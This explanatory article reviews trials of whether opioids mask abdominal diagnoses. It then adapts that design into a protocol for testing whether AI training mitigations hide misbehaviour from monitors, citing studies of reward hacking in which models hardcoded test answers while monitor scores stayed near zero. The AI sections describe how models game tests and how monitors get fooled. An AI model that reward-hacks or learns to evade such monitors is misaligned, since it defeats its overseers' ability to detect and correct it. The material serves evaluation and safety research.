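| Trial | Patients analysed | Signs after the opioid | Correct diagnosis: opioid v placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
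| Pace and Burke (1996) | 71 | No patient lost peritoneal signs | 80% v 61% |
| LoVecchio and colleagues (1997) | 48 | Findings changed in half of the morphine patients | 91% v 94% |
| Thomas and colleagues (2003) | 74 | Changed about as often as with placebo | 64% v 67% |
| Güngör and colleagues (2012) | 80, all aged 65 or over | Rigidity changed more often | 80% v 78% |
| Oğuztürk and colleagues (2012) | 210 | No clear difference | 96% v 94% |

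LoVecchio and colleagues gave the clearest example of pain relief changing a sign with little change in diagnostic accuracy. Patients who arrived with peritoneal signs received 5 mg of morphine, 10 mg of morphine or a placebo. Tenderness and its location changed significantly in both morphine groups but not in the placebo group, yet the doctors' diagnoses were about equally accurate across the groups. But only 16 patients received the placebo, so one more error would have lowered that group's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

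The trial by Thomas and colleagues shows why a placebo group matters. An hour after treatment began, tenderness had changed in 37% of patients on morphine and 35% of those on placebo. The site of the pain had moved in 34% and 41%, respectively. Abdominal disease develops over an hour, and a doctor may not press the same way twice. Without the placebo group, changes that would have happened anyway would have looked like masking by morphine.

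Pace and Burke's 19-point difference in favour of morphine is not strong evidence of a benefit, because the confidence interval ran from −2 to 40 and doctors made three major diagnostic errors in each group. In Güngör's trial, the published interval for a 2-point difference ran from −7 to 13, which seems too narrow for 80 patients. A standard calculation gives roughly −16 to 20, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the changes in rigidity misled anyone.

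In the largest adult trial, Vermeulen and colleagues (1999) gave morphine or placebo to 340 patients with pain in the lower right abdomen, where appendicitis usually hurts. Doctors made the correct decision about surgery for 89% of the morphine group and 91% of the placebo group, a difference of −2 points with an interval from −8 to 5. This estimate is more precise than the one from the Bronx, but Gavriilidis and colleagues judged the trial at high risk of bias on all four of their criteria, which covered randomization and blinding.

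Another trial gave each patient morphine and placebo in turn while they waited for surgery for suspected appendicitis, and 22 patients completed it. Bond reports that examiners changed their recommendation from immediate surgery to observation for two patients after morphine and one after placebo. Cope worried about this kind of error, downgrading an urgent case, but three changes are too few to tell whether morphine made it more likely.

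Payne and Neupane suggest that the effect of pain relief may also depend partly on how the examination is done and who does it. Noble and colleagues (2010) studied a test for an inflamed gallbladder, in which an examiner presses an ultrasound probe over the organ and asks whether that spot hurts most. Of 30 patients given an opioid or a placebo, only one had a different result when an emergency physician repeated the test. After treatment, emergency physicians detected 82% of inflamed gallbladders by this sign, while the radiology department detected 17%. Radiology staff could not interpret the sign in nine patients and attributed three of these cases to pain medication.

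Most of these trials have a weakness that the Bronx trial avoided. *Critically reappraising the literature-driven practice of analgesia administration for acute abdominal pain* (Nissman, Kaplan and Mann, 2003) reviewed four trials that doctors cited in support of early pain relief and found serious design flaws. One of the main objections, Bond explains, was that the same surgeon examined each patient before and after treatment. The surgeon could often guess who had received the opioid and could rely on the first examination when making the second diagnosis. None of the four trials tested a surgeon who saw the patient only after pain relief.

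Three years later, the Bronx trial partly addressed that objection by using a new examiner, although this was an emergency physician rather than a surgeon. The examiners guessed the treatment correctly 63% of the time. Because the trial used a single examination, it could not show which signs the morphine had changed. Two examinations by the same doctor can reveal a changed sign but are a poor test of whether the change would mislead someone else.

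### How pain relief can improve an examination

Patients in severe pain are hard to examine. Some tense their muscles or twist away because they expect the doctor's hand to hurt, and this deliberate bracing can feel much like the reflex tightening caused by an irritated peritoneum. If an opioid reduces the bracing more than the reflex, the doctor can more easily tell the two apart. A review by Ranji and colleagues similarly suggested that relaxation could make the examination for peritoneal signs more reliable, as Wellbery (2007) reports in *Opiates Do Not Change Outcomes in Evaluation of Acute Abdomen*. Patients in less pain may also give a better history, according to *A primary care approach to abdominal pain in adults*.

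The Nigerian trial of tramadol by Agodirin and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence. Of the 46 patients given tramadol, 13 had tenderness that became easier to locate, and 11 flinched less when the doctor touched them. Of the 49 given placebo, 8 and 6 showed these changes, respectively. The doctor changed the diagnosis for 10 patients after tramadol and 2 after placebo. Among patients with a planned operation, the plan changed for 9 of 28 after tramadol and 2 of 32 after placebo.

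Eight of the ten changes brought the diagnosis closer to the final one, so counting every change as harm would wrongly suggest that tramadol had interfered with diagnosis. One patient with suspected appendicitis turned out to have an ovarian cyst, and another with a suspected perforated ulcer had a flare-up without a perforation. The new diagnoses spared both patients an unnecessary operation.

The other two changes were mistakes, though one was the same change that helped two other patients. In all three, the doctor first diagnosed a perforated appendix and then, after tramadol, an unperforated one. The new diagnosis was correct in two of them and led to a better incision. The third patient did have a perforated appendix, so the new diagnosis pointed to the wrong incision. The doctor couldn't have distinguished these cases by the reduced tenderness alone.

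The same doctor examined each patient twice, so the trial doesn't show how well a doctor would have done after tramadol without the first examination. Both changes after placebo were also improvements, so some of the benefit may have come from examining the patient again.

An examination can become more accurate overall while missing more disease. Suppose 40 of 100 patients need surgery. Before pain relief, an examination correctly identifies 36 of them but wrongly flags 24 of the 60 who don't, so it is right about 72 patients. After pain relief, it identifies only 34 of those who need surgery but wrongly flags just 12 of the others, so it is right about 82. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but the examination misses two more patients who need surgery. If a missed perforation is much worse than an unnecessary operation, the more accurate examination could still leave patients worse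 off. A trial therefore needs to report missed disease and false alarms separately.

### Trials in children

Children may find it harder than adults to describe their pain or hold still, so doctors can't assume that adult results apply to them. Kim and colleagues (2002) gave 60 patients aged 5 to 18 morphine or a placebo. An emergency physician and a surgeon each examined them before treatment and again 15 and 30 minutes later. According to Bond, all 21 patients in the morphine group who needed abdominal surgery were still tender after the drug, and nobody missed a case of appendicitis.

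The emergency physicians were right about 21 of the 29 morphine patients before treatment and 24 afterwards. The surgeons were right about 23 before and 24 afterwards. Bond describes this as the first study to show that morphine makes diagnosis in children more accurate, but the evidence for that is weak. The emergency physicians were also right about 24 of the 31 patients on placebo, and Gallagher and colleagues estimated that the trial had only about an 18% chance of detecting a meaningful difference.

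Kokki and colleagues (2005) gave children the opioid oxycodone inside the cheek, which avoided an injection. Surgeons diagnosed 28 of 32 children correctly after oxycodone and 26 of 31 after placebo. They removed a healthy appendix in a similar share of operations in the two groups (23% and 27%). If a diagnosis was still unclear, they re-examined the child for up to nine hours, so a sign the drug had suppressed could return before they decided.

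A third trial measured doctors' confidence in their diagnoses. BestBETs' *Analgesia for children with acute abdominal pain and diagnostic accuracy* reports that average confidence rose from 65.5% to 70.9% after placebo but stayed at about 69% after morphine. Perhaps morphine made the second examination less informative, though the uncertainty ranges for the two changes overlap. Morphine did not lead to obviously worse surgery. Among children who had an operation, surgeons found appendicitis in 24 of 25 given morphine and 22 of 24 given placebo.

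*Opioid analgesia for acute abdominal pain in children* (2014) combined six trials with 342 children and found almost the same risk of a perforated appendix or abscess with an opioid as with placebo. The risk with an opioid was 1.03 times the risk with placebo, but the interval for this ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.93, so the opioid could have nearly halved the risk or nearly doubled it. The reviewers considered the doses in all six trials too low, and the overall difference in pain relief was not statistically clear, so the result is less reassuring about doses high enough to relieve pain.

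### Why reviews of similar trials reach different conclusions

In their 2006 review, *Do opiates affect the clinical evaluation of patients with acute abdominal pain?*, Ranji and colleagues concluded that opioids can change physical signs without clearly increasing management errors, such as delayed or unnecessary surgery. Cochrane's *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain* reached the stronger conclusion that opioids do not increase the risk of error in diagnosis or treatment. In October 2026, Payne and Neupane concluded that the trials do not establish whether opioids affect accuracy, but they still advise doctors not to routinely delay opioids out of concern for the diagnosis.

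The table shows the main results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures for Ranji's review come from Kopitowski, and those for the Cochrane review come from TheNNT's *Opiate Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain*.

| Review | Trials | Changed signs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranji and colleagues (2006) | 12, including three in children | Risk ratio 2.13 (1.14 to 3.98) where the opioid gave clearly better relief | Management errors up by 0.3 points (−4.1 to 4.7) |
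| Cochrane | 8 | Risk ratio 1.23 (0.69 to 2.20) | Risk ratio 0.86 (0.57 to 1.29) for a wrong diagnosis and 0.77 (0.23 to 2.54) for a treatment error |
| Gavriilidis and colleagues (2019) | 12 | Not combined | Odds ratio 0.79 (0.54 to 1.17) for a wrong diagnosis |
| Payne and Neupane (2026) | 16, of which eight assessed diagnosis | Changed in some trials | Not combined |

The reviews differ mainly in how they interpret uncertainty. If doctors misdiagnose 15% of patients on placebo, as in the Bronx trial, Cochrane's interval for a wrong diagnosis puts the error rate with opioids between about 9% and 19%. The most likely value, about 13%, is reassuring, but the data don't exclude an increase of 4 points. For treatment errors, the interval includes more than a doubling of the risk. Cochrane concluded from such results that opioids do not increase error, whereas Payne and Neupane left the question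 open given similarly wide intervals. The evidence supports the more cautious wording, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

Ranji and colleagues acknowledged that a small increase in errors was still possible. In the trials with adequate pain relief, the upper limit for this increase was 3.6 percentage points, which Wellbery converts to one extra error for every 28 patients treated. That may overstate the harm because the review used a strict definition of error. Surgeons accept some unnecessary operations to avoid missing serious disease, and the review may have counted some of these as errors even when the surgeon followed normal practice.

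The reviews also disagree about whether opioids change signs at all. Cochrane's summary says that pain relief "does not mask clinical findings". Ranji and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.51 for changed signs across all the adult trials, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.69, which is also compatible with no effect. A clear effect appeared only when they restricted the analysis to trials in which the opioid relieved pain significantly better than the comparison. Including trials in which the drug didn't work makes masking look rarer than it is, so the restricted estimate is the better guide to what an effective painkiller does.

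The reviews also drew on different sets of trials. Cochrane's latest version is cited as 2022, but its search ended in 2009, so it could not include the later trials by Güngör, Oğuztürk or Agodirin. Payne and Neupane included all three, but not the trials by Attard or Vermeulen, which together enrolled 440 patients. Eight of the 16 trials they included compared methods of pain relief without assessing diagnosis, so their review has less evidence on diagnostic accuracy than its size suggests.

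Combining trials makes an estimate look more precise, but the estimate is useful only if the trials measured much the same thing. Accuracy ranged from 64% in Thomas's trial to 96% in Oğuztürk's, partly because the researchers enrolled different patients and defined accuracy differently. Payne and Neupane therefore did not calculate a combined result. An average could also hide masking that occurs in only one disease. *Opioids for Acute Abdominal Pain* notes that error rates might differ between diseases such as appendicitis and a blocked bowel.

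Reviewers can judge the same trial differently. Gavriilidis and colleagues rated the trials by LoVecchio, Thomas, Güngör and Agodirin at high risk of bias on at least one of four criteria, and only two of their 12 trials at low risk on all four. They still concluded that any opioid is safe "without risk of impairment of diagnostic accuracy", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Payne and Neupane used a newer assessment tool and gave no trial an overall rating of high risk, but a single reviewer made all their assessments, without an independent check.

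The advice to treat pain promptly is consistent with the doubts about diagnostic accuracy. Morphine reliably relieves severe pain, and the trials have not shown that it causes diagnostic errors, so a doctor can reasonably treat the pain now and accept some uncertainty about the risk of error. That choice would be harder to defend for a drug that barely relieved pain.

None of the reviews can rule out rare, serious harm. Bond describes an observational study by Lee and colleagues of 860 patients with abdominal pain, 252 of whom received opioids. Serious outcomes such as perforation, sepsis or death occurred in 12.7% of the patients who received opioids and in about 6% of the others, a figure calculated from the study's totals. The odds were still about twice as high after the researchers adjusted for age, fever and other factors. But doctors tend to give opioids to patients in the worst pain,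 who may also be the sickest, so the study can't show that the drugs caused the difference. Kopitowski cites two retrospective studies that found no difference in appendix perforation between patients who received opioids and those who didn't.

### Why practice changed slowly

Many doctors waited for the surgeon even when they didn't believe that opioids would hide anything important. *Analgesic administration to patients with an acute abdomen* (Wolfe et al., 2000) reports an October 1997 survey sent to 1,000 American emergency physicians, of whom 44% replied. Although 85% thought that cautious use of pain medication did not change important physical findings, 76% gave opioids only after a surgeon had examined the patient, so at least 61% must have held that belief and waited anyway. *Use of Opiate Analgesics for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Nuovo, 2000) gives the same figure for both answers,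 but the original abstract gives the lower figure of 76% for waiting.

The surgeons' views may explain part of this gap. In another survey from the period, which Gallagher and colleagues cite, two-thirds of surgeons believed pain relief interfered with diagnosis. An emergency physician who disagreed would still have to hand the patient over to a surgeon. Only 9% of Wolfe's respondents said a possible reprimand from the surgeon influenced them, so most may have waited out of habit or courtesy, or because they expected the surgeon to arrive soon.

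Specialists in children's medicine were also divided. In a survey that Bond describes, 62% of paediatric surgeons and 41% of paediatric emergency physicians said that opioids mask the physical examination. In *Opinion survey of analgesia for abdominal pain in Israeli emergency departments* (2004), 90% of physicians said that opioids impede diagnosis to some extent, but 58% supported giving them at least some of the time.

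Current guidance favours early pain relief. The American College of Emergency Physicians recommends treating acute pain promptly. Doctors at a Tokyo hospital, writing in *37th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2017), describe guidelines that strongly recommend pain relief as early as possible, whatever the cause of an acute abdomen, but report that patients still often wait for it. In Nigeria, Agodirin and colleagues found that withholding pain relief remained common in 2013.

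Some emergency physicians had stopped waiting for the surgeon much earlier. When Nissman and colleagues telephoned one physician at each of 60 American hospitals, 59 said they gave pain relief before the surgeon's examination, but only nine of those said they always told the surgeon first. A surgeon who doesn't know about the morphine may conclude from a soft abdomen that nothing is seriously wrong, instead of examining the patient again when the drug wears off.

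## Designing the same test for an AI mitigation

A developer can test whether a mitigation masks misbehaviour by adapting the design of the Bronx morphine trial, in which investigators compared each physician's first diagnosis with a final one. In the AI version, a monitor reads a transcript of what a model wrote and did on one task, and a hidden test of the model's behaviour shows whether the monitor was right.

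### The protocol

The trial has two groups of models, or arms, which differ only in the mitigation.

1. The developer copies one checkpoint many times, then trains half of the copies with the mitigation and half without it, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps.
2. Each training run gets its own random seed, the number that sets the chance choices in that run.
3. Every finished model attempts the same set of new tasks.
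4. A behavioural check labels each transcript as misbehaviour or not. Neither the training process nor the monitor has access to this check.
5. The monitor scores the transcripts in random order, with no label to show which arm they came from.
6. The developer compares how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in each arm at the same rate of false alarms. The extra misses have to stay within a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss, which the developer fixed before the trial.

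The arm without the mitigation has to go through the same training, because signs of misbehaviour can fade without it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reasoning can start to hide misbehaviour even when training puts no pressure on the reasoning. A developer who compared the treated models with the original checkpoint would attribute that change to the mitigation too.

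One of their experiments also shows how a behavioural check can work. The model writes a short program that should pass three tests, but it sees only two of them. A general solution should pass all three, while a program that hardcodes the answers to the visible tests will usually fail the hidden one. The hidden test serves the same purpose as surgery and six weeks of follow-up did in the Bronx. Coding suits this design because hidden tests are easy to create. A developer studying deception would find it much harder to come up with an equivalent.

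Blinding is easier with a program than with a physician, but it can still fail. A mitigation may change a model's style so much that the monitor responds to the style instead of the misbehaviour. The developer can check for this by asking a separate model to guess which arm each output came from, as the Bronx researchers asked their physicians to guess the treatment. Nobody should adjust the monitor after seeing results from either arm.

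### What counts as a miss

Suppose a monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert above 50. A mitigation that makes the model's writing blander might lower every score by 10 points. The monitor would then catch less misbehaviour and raise fewer false alarms, but moving the threshold to 40 would undo both changes, so this isn't masking. The developer can avoid mistaking it for masking by setting a separate threshold for each arm, such as the score that only 1% of that arm's honest transcripts exceed, and then counting misses.

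The developer should set these thresholds on transcripts used for nothing else in the trial. This requires many transcripts, because at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even 1,000 honest ones produce only about 10 false alarms.

Unlike morphine, which doesn't cure appendicitis, a mitigation is supposed to reduce the underlying problem, in this case misbehaviour. Any difference in the amount of disease between the groups in the Bronx was therefore due to chance, but a mitigation can change how much misbehaviour there is to detect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 untreated transcripts contain reward hacking and the monitor misses 15 of them. After the mitigation, 20 of 1,000 contain it and the monitor misses 10. The monitor now misses a larger share of the hacks, 50% instead of 15%, but fewer in total.

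The total measures how much harm gets past the monitor now. The developer also needs the share to judge how far to trust a lack of alerts later, when the model faces new tasks and may misbehave more. The share is the better main outcome for a trial of masking, but a developer who reported only the share could reject a mitigation that had made the model safer.

A successful mitigation also means the trial needs more transcripts, because only transcripts that contain misbehaviour can be used to test whether the monitor misses it. To collect 800 of them, the developer needs 8,000 transcripts if the model misbehaves 10% of the time, but 40,000 if it misbehaves 2% of the time.

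### Choosing the margin

In medicine, researchers use a non-inferiority trial to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out the usual rule that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −4 to 3 passes and an interval from −7 to 6 fails, even though both include zero. The agency strongly discourages researchers from choosing or changing a margin after seeing the data, because they would struggle to show that the results hadn't influenced the choice.

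The margin should be the smallest loss that would make the developer reject the mitigation. If a monitor normally catches 85% of misbehaviour, a loss of 5 percentage points raises the misses from 15 to 20 per 100 cases, an increase of a third. A loss of 12 points raises them to 27, nearly double. Medical researchers often accept margins in this range. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* reports a median of 8 points among trials that set the margin as a difference in percentages.

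*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) took a stricter approach in comparing safety scores for models running inside different scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work. It set a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, and only 4 of 12 comparisons met it.

The European guideline also describes how to derive a margin from what the older treatment is known to achieve. If earlier trials show that a drug beats placebo by at least 10 points, a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of its benefit. For a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the counterpart of placebo is the same monitor without access to that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning adds at least 15 points to the monitor's sensitivity. A margin of 5 points would then preserve at least two-thirds of that benefit, but a margin of 12 would guarantee only a fifth.

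Removing the reasoning also checks whether the trial could detect masking. If the monitor catches just as much without the reasoning in the untreated arm, it never depended on the reasoning, and the trial can't show whether the mitigation masks anything in it. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial with little power to detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. A poor non-inferiority trial can therefore appear to succeed, whereas a poor superiority trial tends to fail.

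The same thing can happen if the mitigation barely works. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes how poor delivery of a treatment can hide real differences, as weak painkillers may have done in some early pain trials. The developer therefore needs to confirm that the mitigation changed the behaviour it targeted before concluding that it left the signal intact.

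Axelsson also warns about repeated use of the same margin. If each of four successive mitigations lowers sensitivity by 5 points and the developer compares each one only with the version before it, all four could pass while sensitivity falls from 85% to 65%. Also comparing each version with the original untreated checkpoint would reveal the cumulative loss.

### How many transcripts the trial needs

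For an outcome with two possible values, such as caught or missed, the number of misbehaving transcripts in each arm is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²*,

where *p* is the sensitivity that the developer expects in both arms and *d* is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 95% interval. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of passing if the mitigation truly makes no difference. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use a general version of this formula that also allows the two arms to differ.

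With an expected sensitivity of 85%, 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.255, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 2. Dividing that by the square of the margin gives the number of transcripts needed per arm, which is about 800 for a margin of 5 points (0.05) and about 140 for a margin of 12 (0.12). The Bronx trial had about 76 patients in each group, enough by the same formula for a margin of roughly 16 points.

A smaller trial may show no significant difference simply because it is small. Suppose a mitigation lowers sensitivity from 85% to 80%, and a developer tests it with 140 misbehaving transcripts per arm. The trial has only about a 20% chance of detecting the loss, even though the mitigation has increased misses by a third.

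If the monitor catches 119 of 140 cases without the mitigation and 116 of 140 with it, the catch rate falls by about 2 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the change runs from about −11 to 6 points. The result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of 11 points, so the mitigation would pass a test that allows a loss of up to 12 points but not one that allows only 5.

Researchers often claim equivalence when a test has merely failed to find a difference. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence, and 59 of them made this mistake. It is also easy to make with language models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, the researchers committed in advance not to "interpret failure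 to reject a difference as equivalence".

### Why training runs count for more than transcripts

The formula assumes that transcripts are independent, but transcripts from one training run come from the same model. If that model has learned to reason in a way the monitor can't follow, the monitor will miss many of its hacks, and checking another thousand transcripts from the same run will only show the same problem.

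Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. The researcher has run one experiment with a million observations. Similarly, in a trial of a training method, the independent unit is the training run.

Medical researchers meet this problem when they assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. They measure it with the intracluster correlation, here the within-run correlation, which is the share of the total variation that lies between groups:

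*ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)*.

They then multiply the sample size by the design effect, *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the number of observations in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 20 students and a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, which nearly doubles the sample.

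With 100 misbehaving transcripts from each training run and the same correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. This raises the required sample from 800 transcripts per arm to about 4,760, or 48 training runs per arm.

Collecting more transcripts from each run reduces the number of runs needed only up to a point. Even with unlimited transcripts per run, the test would need 40 runs (*n* × *ρ* = 800 × 0.05). For this reason, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) advises researchers who have the choice to add more groups instead of making each group larger.

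| Margin | Misbehaving transcripts per arm, if independent | Runs per arm with 100 such transcripts each | Runs per arm with unlimited transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,000 | 298 | 250 |
| 5 points | 800 | 48 | 40 |
| 8 points | 310 | 19 | 16 |
| 12 points | 140 | 9 | 7 |

With a sensitivity of 85%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that sensitivity varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so the monitor might catch 77% of hacks in one run and 93% in another.

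Few AI experiments include dozens of training runs per arm. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models towards two objectives with three seeds each, and the results varied more between seeds than between objectives. For one objective, the measured effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third, so a single run could have shown an effect in either direction.

The number of training runs needed depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether the monitor works on the model they are about to release can sample transcripts from that model without further training runs. But if they compare one treated model with one untreated model and find a difference, they can't tell whether the mitigation or the random seed caused it. They also can't assume that the mitigation will behave the same way in the next model.

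### The same score with very different behaviour

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for requiring several runs and a hidden check. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. Training rewarded the model for passing the visible test, so it could score well by hardcoding the expected answer. They tried to prevent this by lowering the reward when a monitor detected signs of hardcoding, which made the monitor part of the mitigation.

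Zhou and Tao first tested four monitors on 256 saved answers, half of which were hacks. Three of the monitors scored a hack above an honest answer between 73% and 78% of the time. The fourth did no better than chance, so they dropped it. Of the remaining three, SCL and Cut use the model's reasoning text, and the third is a probe that reads internal activations. They trained three models with each of these monitors, changing only the seed, and then checked 128 answers from each model against the hidden tests.

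| Monitor used in training | Monitor's score at the end of training | Answers that hacked, by run |
|---|---|---|
| SCL | Median of zero in all three runs | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Cut | Median of zero in all three runs | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | Near zero in all three runs | 95%, 97%, 96% |

All six models trained with SCL or Cut ended with a median monitor score of zero, although their rates of hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. Someone who saw only the monitor's scores could not have distinguished a model that hacked occasionally from one that hacked almost every time. The average scores did not help either, because among the three Cut models, the one that hacked most had the lowest average.

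A single model trained without any monitor hacked in 98% of its answers, and its median score on the SCL measure was 1, the maximum. In all three SCL runs the score was 0, but in two of them the model still hacked in about nine out of ten answers. A developer who compared only the scores might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The probe failed for a different reason. In the offline test, it read the model's activations at the end of the program. During training, it read them later, after a fixed question and answer about honesty that the training software had added. At that position its score was close to zero from the first recorded step, so it put almost no pressure on the model. The near-zero score therefore reflected a measurement error, not masking. Developers should validate a monitor at the position where training will use it, and be suspicious of a score that never changes.

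The developer should also fix the length of training in advance and make it long enough to resemble the real training run, because models can switch to near-constant hacking late in training. In the experiment, training lasted 120 steps, and the models that switched did so anywhere from step 28 to step 96. A trial that stopped at step 90 would have missed the last of them, and the three models that hadn't switched by step 120 might have done so later.

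Zhou and Tao also repeated one of the Cut runs because in the first attempt the model had stopped producing programs that passed even the visible test. They disclose this, and it doesn't affect their main finding. In a trial comparing two arms, such a repeat would be a problem because the mitigation might have caused the failure. Medical researchers usually analyse every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned. A developer should likewise keep failed runs in the analysis, or set the rule for excluding them before the trial starts.

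The study covers only one model with 8 billion parameters, one kind of task and three runs per monitor, with settings that let the model drift far from its starting point. It shows that a low score can accompany very different behaviour, but not how often this happens or which monitor is better. Even if every SCL run had turned to near-constant hacking and no Cut run had, a standard test would give a *p*-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. According to Hemming and Taljaard, reaching that threshold takes at least four groups per arm.

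The hidden tests are also imperfect, because a genuine attempt with a bug can pass the visible test and fail a hidden one. When people reviewed 126 apparent hacks from the run without a monitor, they classed 82% as hardcoded answers and did not classify the rest further.

The results also suggest that a within-run correlation of 0.05 may be far too optimistic. A rough calculation from the hacking rates of the six SCL and Cut models gives about 0.67. At that value, 128 answers from one model carry about as much information as one or two independent answers, and a trial with a margin of 5 points would need more than 500 runs per arm. The correlation could be very different for how often a monitor misses the hacks, so a developer should estimate it for the trial's own outcome from a few pilot runs before choosing the number of runs.

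The trial is feasible for small models. Zhou and Tao's ten runs took about 200 hours of computing on A100 chips, or 20 hours each, so 96 runs, 48 per arm, would take about 1,900 hours. Nobody could repeat a frontier model's full training that many times. A developer could instead apply the mitigation in short training runs from one frontier checkpoint, test it on smaller models and assume that the result carries over, or accept a wider margin and acknowledge that the trial can rule out only a large loss.

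### Guan and colleagues' measure of monitorability

A trial needs tasks that reliably produce misbehaviour, and a score for how well the monitor detects it. Guan and colleagues (2025) proposed both in *Monitoring Monitorability*. As Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe them, the tests come in three types:

- Intervention tests change the model's input or environment, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model.
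- Process tests ask whether a monitor can find a valid route to the answer in the reasoning when the model has answered correctly.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether a monitor can detect behaviour that researchers have labelled separately from the model's actions or outputs, such as reward hacking on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

Outcome-property tests fit the trial best because they supply an independent label. Guan and colleagues also compared monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything, which shows how much each source of evidence contributes.

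The basic score that Xiong and colleagues used to follow a model through training multiplies sensitivity by specificity, the share of innocent transcripts that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The score is useful for that purpose, but it can hide a trade-off between false alarms and missed misbehaviour. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity, which raises a false alarm on half of all honest work, scores 0.45. So does one with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which misses half of the misbehaviour. The protocol fixes the false-alarm rate, so fewer errors of one kind can't make up for more of the other.

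Intervention tests need a further correction, because a model may have given the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer in 50% of attempts with the hint and 20% without it. The hint then influenced at least 60% of the hinted answers given when it was present, since (50 − 20) / 50 = 0.6. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 45% of those answers, Guan and colleagues divide 0.45 by 0.6 and get a sensitivity of 75%.

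Fu and colleagues proved that this figure is an upper limit, reached only if every alert fell on an answer that the hint had caused. If as many alerts as possible fell on the other answers, the monitor would have caught only (0.45 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.6, or about 8%, of the answers caused by the hint. The true figure could be anywhere between 8% and 75%, and more transcripts would not narrow the range.

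The choice of limit can change whether a model appears to have improved. After Fu and colleagues trained one small model to be easier to monitor, its score on one set of tasks rose by about 12 points using the upper limit but fell by about 6 using the lower. The two limits are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so a developer can avoid the problem by choosing tasks on which the behaviour almost never occurs without the intervention.

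A drop in any of these scores isn't enough to identify the cause. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways a monitor can perform worse than the reasoning would allow. It may misread how the model's reasoning leads to its output, or it may fail to recognise misbehaviour even when it knows the output. If a stronger monitor recovers the lost sensitivity on the same transcripts, the evidence is still in the text and the developer can replace the monitor. If no monitor recovers it, the mitigation has probably removed the evidence.

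### Separating the mitigation from changes in ability

A mitigation may also change how well a model does its tasks, which can affect how easy the model is to monitor. If untreated models solve 75% of the problems and treated models solve 60%, a difference in their reasoning might come from the lost ability rather than from anything specific to the mitigation.

In *Reasoning under pressure*, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) studied how training incentives, such as penalties for long reasoning and for drifting away from the original model, affect monitorability. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, MacDermott and colleagues controlled for task accuracy to isolate the effect of the incentives, and still found that rewarding a model for defeating its monitor made it harder to monitor. A change in accuracy therefore can't account for the whole loss of monitorability.

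A fixed adjustment won't work because the relationship between ability and monitorability varies. Xiong and colleagues found that the two rose together in some combinations of model and subject and moved in opposite directions in others. In a trial, the developer could use checkpoints saved during training to compare models from the two arms at similar accuracy.

The comparison between models matched on accuracy should accompany the main result, not replace it. If a mitigation makes a model harder to monitor by changing its ability, matching will hide part of the harm. The matched comparison helps explain why the monitor misses more, but the developer will deploy the model with the ability it has after the mitigation, so the unmatched comparison should be judged against the margin.

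## Reading a signal that treatment has altered: anticoagulants, PSA and reasoning text

Many patients are already taking a drug when a doctor first tests them. It is too late for a pre-treatment sample, so the doctor has to work out what the result would have been without the drug. Anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, can make this hard because they alter the results of several tests that doctors use to look for clots and their causes.

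### Heparin and the D-dimer test

D-dimer is a fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. A low level helps doctors rule out a clot in the leg or lung. Heparin stops new clots from forming, so the body has less to break down and the level falls.

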